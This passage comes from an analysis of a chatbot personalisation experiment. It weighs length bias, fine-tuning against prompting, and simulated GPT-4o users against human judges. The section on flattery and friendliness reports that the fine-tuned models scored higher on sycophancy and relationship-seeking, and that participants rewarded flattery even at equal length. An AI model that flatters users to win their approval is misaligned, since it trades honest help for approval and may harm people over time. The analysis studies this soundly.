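| Ranked first (odds ratio) | Personal | 1.70 (1.51 to 1.92) | 1.19 (p < 0.05) |
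| Ranked first (odds ratio) | Pooled | 1.60 (1.42 to 1.82) | 1.19 (p < 0.05) |
| Ranked first (odds ratio) | Prompted | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.93) | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.17) |
| Rating (points out of 100) | Personal | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) | +3.26 (1.95 to 4.57) |
| Rating (points out of 100) | Pooled | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) | +2.54 (1.24 to 3.84) |
| Rating (points out of 100) | Prompted | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) | −1.96 (−3.25 to −0.67) |

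Before adjusting for length, fine-tuning beat the generic model and prompting did worse than no personalisation. In first choices, adjusting for length nearly eliminates both the pooled model's lead and the prompted system's deficit. The personal model keeps a small lead, with a confidence interval that only just excludes a tie.

Willingness to pay followed the unadjusted order. Compared with the generic model, participants offered $0.43 a week more for the personal model, $0.33 more for the pooled model and $0.22 less for the prompted system. They learned only afterwards that no subscriptions were available. The fine-tuned models also kept their lead on emotional wellbeing, the topic their fine-tuning had not covered.

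### How much of the gap between personal and prompted goes away

The table compares every system with the generic model, but a developer choosing a personalisation method needs to compare the personal and prompted systems with each other. Dividing their odds ratios gives this comparison. For first choices, the gap in log-odds before and after adjustment is

$$\ln\frac{1.46}{0.80} = 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{1.14}{0.98} = 0.15$$

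so the adjustment removes 75% of it. The same calculation works for the other outcomes, with simple subtraction for the ratings.

| Outcome | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice (log-odds) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Ranked first (log-odds) | 0.75 | 0.17 | 77% |
| Rating (points) | 9.4 | 5.2 | 44% |

Converted to win rates, the first-choice result means that people would prefer the personal model's answer to the prompted system's about 65% of the time as delivered, but only 54% of the time if the answers were equally long. The unadjusted gap has a standard error of 0.07. If the adjusted gap of 0.15 has a similar standard error, it is a little over two standard errors from zero, so the difference is probably real but may be very small.

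The size of the length effect supports this calculation. The personal and prompted systems' first answers differed by about 93 characters on average. At the earlier slope of 0.45 log-odds per 100 characters, that difference amounts to 0.42, close to the 0.45 that the adjustment removed. The two figures need not match exactly, because the slope comes from a regression that also controls for the style of the answers.

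As with any length adjustment, the 75% is the share of the gap that goes with length, not the share due to bias.

More of the gap remains in the ratings, possibly because of how the regression estimates the effect of length. The choice and ranking regressions compare four systems within one trial, while the rating regression also compares different trials from the same person. If someone has a long conversation about one subject and a short one about another and likes both equally, that would weaken the estimated effect of length and leave more of the gap.

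### Why the first answer's length is the better control

Kirk and colleagues adjusted first choices for the length of the first answer, but they adjusted rankings and ratings for the total length of a system's text in the conversation. The first adjustment is easier to interpret, because people's liking for a system could not yet have affected how much it wrote.

Total length also reflects how much people chose to talk to each system. They sent the personal model 0.10 more messages per conversation than the generic model (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16) and tended to reply to it first. Adjusting for total length therefore probably removes some of the personal model's real advantage.

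This may be why adjusting the rankings lowers the personal model's log-odds of ranking first by 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the pooled model. For first choices, adjustment lowers both models' log-odds by 0.25. The adjusted ranking and rating results are therefore more likely to understate the personal model's appeal, and the first-choice result is the best basis for comparing the models at equal length.

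### Did learning individual preferences help?

Kirk and colleagues argue that personalising to the individual has a benefit beyond longer text, because the personal model still beats the generic model after adjusting for length. But the personal model was also preference-trained on everyone's choices, which could explain the result without any individual parameters. The pooled model had that training too, so it is the relevant comparison.

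In first choices, the personal model leads the pooled model by 0.11 in log-odds, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53% between the two. The p-value is 0.045, or 0.054 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The lead is still 0.11 after adjusting for length, as expected if the two models' answers are about equally long. So length doesn't explain the lead, but the lead is small and could be due to chance.

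In the later judgements, the two models' chances of ranking first did not differ reliably before length adjustment (p = 0.31), and they tie at 1.19 after it. The personal model's average rating was 1.46 points higher, which remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Length adjustment halves this difference to 0.72 points, about the same as the standard error of the unadjusted difference. Given the problem with total length, the drop is not strong evidence against the personal model, but the adjusted difference doesn't support a clear benefit either.

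Asking participants which answer feels most personalised is not a good test of personalisation. In 79.4% of trials, they picked the same first answer as their favourite and as the most personalised. They also chose the pooled model as the most personalised more often than the prompted system, although only the prompted system had a description of them. People may feel that an answer suits them because they like it.

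Five or so conversations and ten numbers may not have been enough to capture someone's tastes, and without that the personal model couldn't have shown a large individual benefit. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may also have been partly adapted to these people already, since its training data included their choices and they may have raised the same subjects again. The experiment didn't compare a participant's own personal model with someone else's, so it can't show whether the small lead came from individual fit or from a general improvement.

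*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, student research at Delft University of Technology, found a similarly uncertain benefit from personalising to individuals in the original PRISM data. Its method shifts a model's internal activations in a direction associated with people's preferences, without training the model. A separate direction for each user predicted choices better than one direction for everyone, but with 197 records the difference was within sampling error. The test used existing answers, so nobody judged new ones.

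On current evidence, PRISM-X supports preference training more strongly than it supports training for each individual. These results suggest that a developer who can fine-tune only one model would lose little by using the pooled one.

### Flattery, friendliness and specific detail

Fine-tuning changed more than length. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the systems' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete content that fits the user's situation, and opinionatedness meant willingness to take a position.

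The fine-tuned models scored higher than the other systems on relationship-seeking (by 0.63 points), sycophancy (0.50) and specificity (0.46), and lower on opinionatedness (0.11). These differences are not adjusted for length, so some of the increases may occur because longer answers have more room for compliments or details.

The researchers did control for length when they examined which traits people rewarded. Among conversations of equal length and with the same scores on the other traits, one extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.35 to 5.42). The increase was 2.25 points for sycophancy (1.82 to 2.69) and 1.11 for relationship-seeking (0.55 to 1.66). Opinionatedness made no reliable difference to ratings.

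Multiplying each trait's increase by its association with ratings gives a rough idea of where the fine-tuned models' lead came from.

| Feature | Increase with fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Rating points associated with the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length of all answers (hundreds of characters) | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
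| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Together these come to about 6 points, while the fine-tuned models' average lead over the other two systems was about 6.9 points. The calculation treats associations as effects, but a conversation that is going well may itself lead to friendlier and more specific answers. Still, it suggests that specific detail contributed at least as much as length, and that flattery and friendliness also contributed.

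Much of the advantage that specific answers had in the first choice was also associated with their length. Each additional point of specificity multiplied the odds of a first answer being chosen by 1.57 when the regression left out length, and by 1.28 when it included length. Adjusting for length may therefore have removed some credit for useful detail, as it did in the invented dataset.

GPT-5.4 gave very similar scores when it graded the same conversation again, with reliability above 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This repeatability doesn't show that people would have agreed with the grades, and an automatic grader may also mistake length for specificity.

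People rewarded sycophancy even at equal length, so a penalty that made the fine-tuned models as brief as the prompted system would still leave them with an incentive to flatter. Kirk and colleagues warn that short tests like this one can reward behaviour that harms people over longer periods, although their experiment did not measure such harm.

### Simulated users share the preference for length

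Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment to see whether simulated users could replace the real ones. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's demographic details and written preferences. In one version it read the four conversations from the real trial and ranked the systems. In the other it held its own conversations before ranking the systems.

With human judges, each additional 100 characters in a whole conversation multiplied a system's odds of ranking first by 1.15, after controlling for the four traits. The effect was almost the same when GPT-4o judged the human conversations, and slightly weaker, at about 1.12, when GPT-4o judged conversations it had held itself as a simulated user. This is one of the few direct comparisons of how much people and an LLM judge reward length. It covers only GPT-4o and short conversations, but in this experiment using simulated users did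 not protect against length bias.

The systems' strengths estimated from simulated judgements had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with those estimated from human rankings, depending on the version. But with only four systems, a high correlation is easy to get when two do well and two do badly. Simulated and human judges also both tended to favour long answers, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the fine-tuned models were better.

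Simulated users were much worse at predicting what a particular person would choose:

| Prediction of a participant's top-ranked system | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the human conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings from the same trial | 68.8% |

The last row shows that people's own rankings and ratings often disagreed, which limits the accuracy of any prediction, but GPT-4o fell far short of that limit. Anyone testing whether a model suits an individual user needs this kind of accuracy more than a correct overall ranking.

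The order of the systems affected GPT-4o's rankings far more than people's. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the system in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the one in the last position best in 7.2%. People did so in 24.1% and 28.6% of trials. Randomising the order prevents this bias from favouring any system on average, but the bias still makes individual judgements less informative.

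Simulated users also praised the systems more than people did, disclosed more about themselves and wrote in a more polished style. They tended to discuss general policy debates such as universal basic income, while people also brought up immigration, abortion and recent news. More sycophancy from a human user predicted more sycophancy in the model's next reply, but more from a simulated user predicted less. Tests on simulated users could therefore underestimate how much flattery builds up over a real conversation.

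### How far the results apply

The prompted system was a weak comparison. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were not optimised and that the open models they used were small, so prompting might do better with a leading commercial model. The richer user description, which averaged 581 tokens, did not produce reliably better results than the 175-token demographic one. This may reflect the quality of the descriptions or the models' ability to use them, so it doesn't show that user descriptions are useless in general.

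Unexpectedly, prompted systems with 70 billion parameters were rated 6.0 points lower than those with 8 billion (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). Combining the published regressions gives average ratings, in the absence of errors, of roughly 65 for the personal model, 59 for the generic model, 58 for the smaller prompted model and 52 for the larger one. Most of the prompted system's deficit therefore came from the larger model. When both use the same underlying model, personal fine-tuning leads prompting by about 7 points before any length adjustment, instead of 9.4.

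Technical failures affected 6.7% of conversations. When a system failed on its first answer, its rating fell by about 56 points. The pooled model failed most often, so ignoring the failures would make personal fine-tuning look better. Without correction, the personal model's lead over the pooled model in first choices would be 0.21 in log-odds, about twice the reported figure. Controlling for the failures and dropping every trial that contained one both give 0.11, so the corrected figure is fairly trustworthy.

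A two-minute conversation with four systems at once is also unlike ordinary use. People had little time to check facts and could compare lengths at a glance. PRISM-X can't show whether someone who uses one chatbot every day comes to prefer shorter answers, or values a system more as it learns about them.

Participants' attitudes to the methods don't clearly favour fine-tuning either. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combined usefulness, control and comfort, they gave about 76 to personalisation based on their written preferences, which a prompt can use directly, and about 73 to personalisation based on their ratings of answers. They gave about 61 to personalisation based on demographic details, which all the prompted systems used.

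There appears to be no published reanalysis of PRISM-X yet. One useful check would be to repeat the first-choice analysis using only trials where the four answers were similar in length. Another would be to compare participants' choices with their written preferences, some of which asked for brief answers and others for expansive ones. If people who asked for brevity still chose the longer answers, that would be evidence that the judgements favoured longer answers than they wanted. But if they chose shorter ones, a single length adjustment for everyone would hide a real difference in taste.
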